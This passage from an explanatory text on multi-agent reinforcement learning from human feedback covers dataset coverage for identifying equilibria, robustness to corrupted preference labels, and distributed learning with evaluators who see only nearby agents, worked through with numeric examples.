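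is small, where $\pi^*_{-i}$ means that everyone except agent $i$ follows the equilibrium. With five robots and ten possible policies each, there are 100,000 joint policies, but the equilibrium and all its unilateral deviations make up only 46 of them. The condition doesn't ensure that the equilibrium is a good one. To confirm that both right is an equilibrium in the corridor, an algorithm needs data on the two mismatches but never has to see both robots keep left.

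The proof matters less for a team with a single shared reward, because such a team can in principle learn like one large robot with many joints. In practice, variety helped in cooperative tasks too. Zhang and colleagues trained teams on four mixtures of runs, and a program supplied the labels. The table shows the returns on two of the tasks (higher is better). In Reference, two agents must tell each other where to go, and in Overcooked they share a kitchen.

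| Runs in the dataset | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | −29.0 | 3 |
| ¾ experts, ¼ random | −18.8 | 35 |
| ½ experts, ¼ one weaker agent among experts, ¼ random | −18.8 | 222 |
| ¼ each: experts, one weaker agent among experts, weaker team, random | −18.9 | 239 |

The reward model could learn almost nothing from expert runs alone. Adding random runs was enough for Reference, but Overcooked also needed runs in which one agent was weaker than its teammates. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for their theory. But the runs with one weaker agent were also the only ones of intermediate quality in that mixture, so runs in which the whole team was weaker might have helped just as much. The mixture made little difference on an easier task. On a chasing task that required precise movement, the share of expert runs mattered more than variety.

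Comparing runs in which only one robot's behaviour changes could also reduce the supervisor's work. If two runs differ only in what robot 3 does, the supervisor can judge robot 3 by deciding which team did better, without estimating anyone's contribution. Five hundred such pairs would provide 100 labels for each of five robots. When one person teaches team members in turn, as in round-robin behaviour cloning, some runs already have one member departing from its learned policy. But chance events and the teammates' reactions can also change the result, so each robot would need several pairs. Changes that require two robots would still need separate comparisons.

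### Wrong labels in a team dataset

Separate labels for each agent create more opportunities for mistakes. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies datasets in which an attacker has changed a fraction $\epsilon$ of the samples. Each sample is a pair of runs with one label per agent, and it counts as corrupted if the attacker changed even one label. If five evaluators each spoiled a random 3% of their labels, about 14% of the samples would be corrupted.

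Nika and colleagues use a version of logistic regression that resists corrupted labels, then look for the joint policy that leaves the agents with the least to gain from changing their own policies. They prove limits on that remaining gain. Ignoring constants, the limit for $n$ agents and $m$ samples is roughly

$$n\,\epsilon+\frac{n}{\sqrt m}\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\sqrt{\epsilon}+\frac{n}{\sqrt m}$$

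The smaller limit applies if the data cover every direction in which behaviour can vary, and the larger one if they cover only an equilibrium and its unilateral deviations. With 1% corruption, the part due to wrong labels is $0.01n$ in the smaller limit and $0.1n$ in the larger. A dataset just varied enough to identify an equilibrium therefore gives weaker protection against tampering. Collecting more samples doesn't reduce the part due to wrong labels if the attacker corrupts the same share of the data.

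Both methods require an impractical amount of computing, so Nika and colleagues also give a faster algorithm that finds a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the agents base their actions on a shared signal, and none would gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. For example, two robots meeting in a corridor could use the signal to agree on which side to pass.

### Evaluators who see only nearby robots

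In a large network, such as a city's traffic lights, no evaluator could watch every agent. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore show each agent's evaluators only the agents within $\kappa$ links of it. Every agent makes a small random change $v_i$ to its policy's parameters, and the whole network runs once with the old policies and once with the changed ones. Evaluators then compare the two runs in their own neighbourhood, and the method uses these comparisons without fitting a reward model.

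If 7 of 10 evaluators prefer the run with the changes, the Bradley–Terry formula implies a reward difference of $\log(0.7/0.3)=0.85$, and the agent moves its parameters in the direction of $v_i$. If only 3 prefer it, the difference is $-0.85$ and the agent moves the opposite way. We can't tell from a single comparison whose change helped, because all the agents changed at once. But each agent picks its change independently, so the effects of its neighbours' changes tend to average out over many rounds.

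This way of dividing credit needs a very large number of answers. Assuming 1,000 updates, 10 pairs of runs per update and 10 evaluators per pair, each agent would need 100,000 answers, which would take 139 hours at 5 seconds each. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses more queries than a more complicated alternative. They tested it in a simulated grid world and a predator–prey game, and suggest using a trained preference model in place of people.

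A small neighbourhood also works best when distant effects matter little. Dai and colleagues prove that the error from ignoring distant agents is at most proportional to $\gamma^{\kappa+1}$. Extending the neighbourhood from one link to five reduces this limit by 34% when the discount factor is 0.9, but by only 4% when it is 0.99. With the higher discount factor, evaluators who see only nearby agents could therefore miss much of what matters for long-term behaviour.
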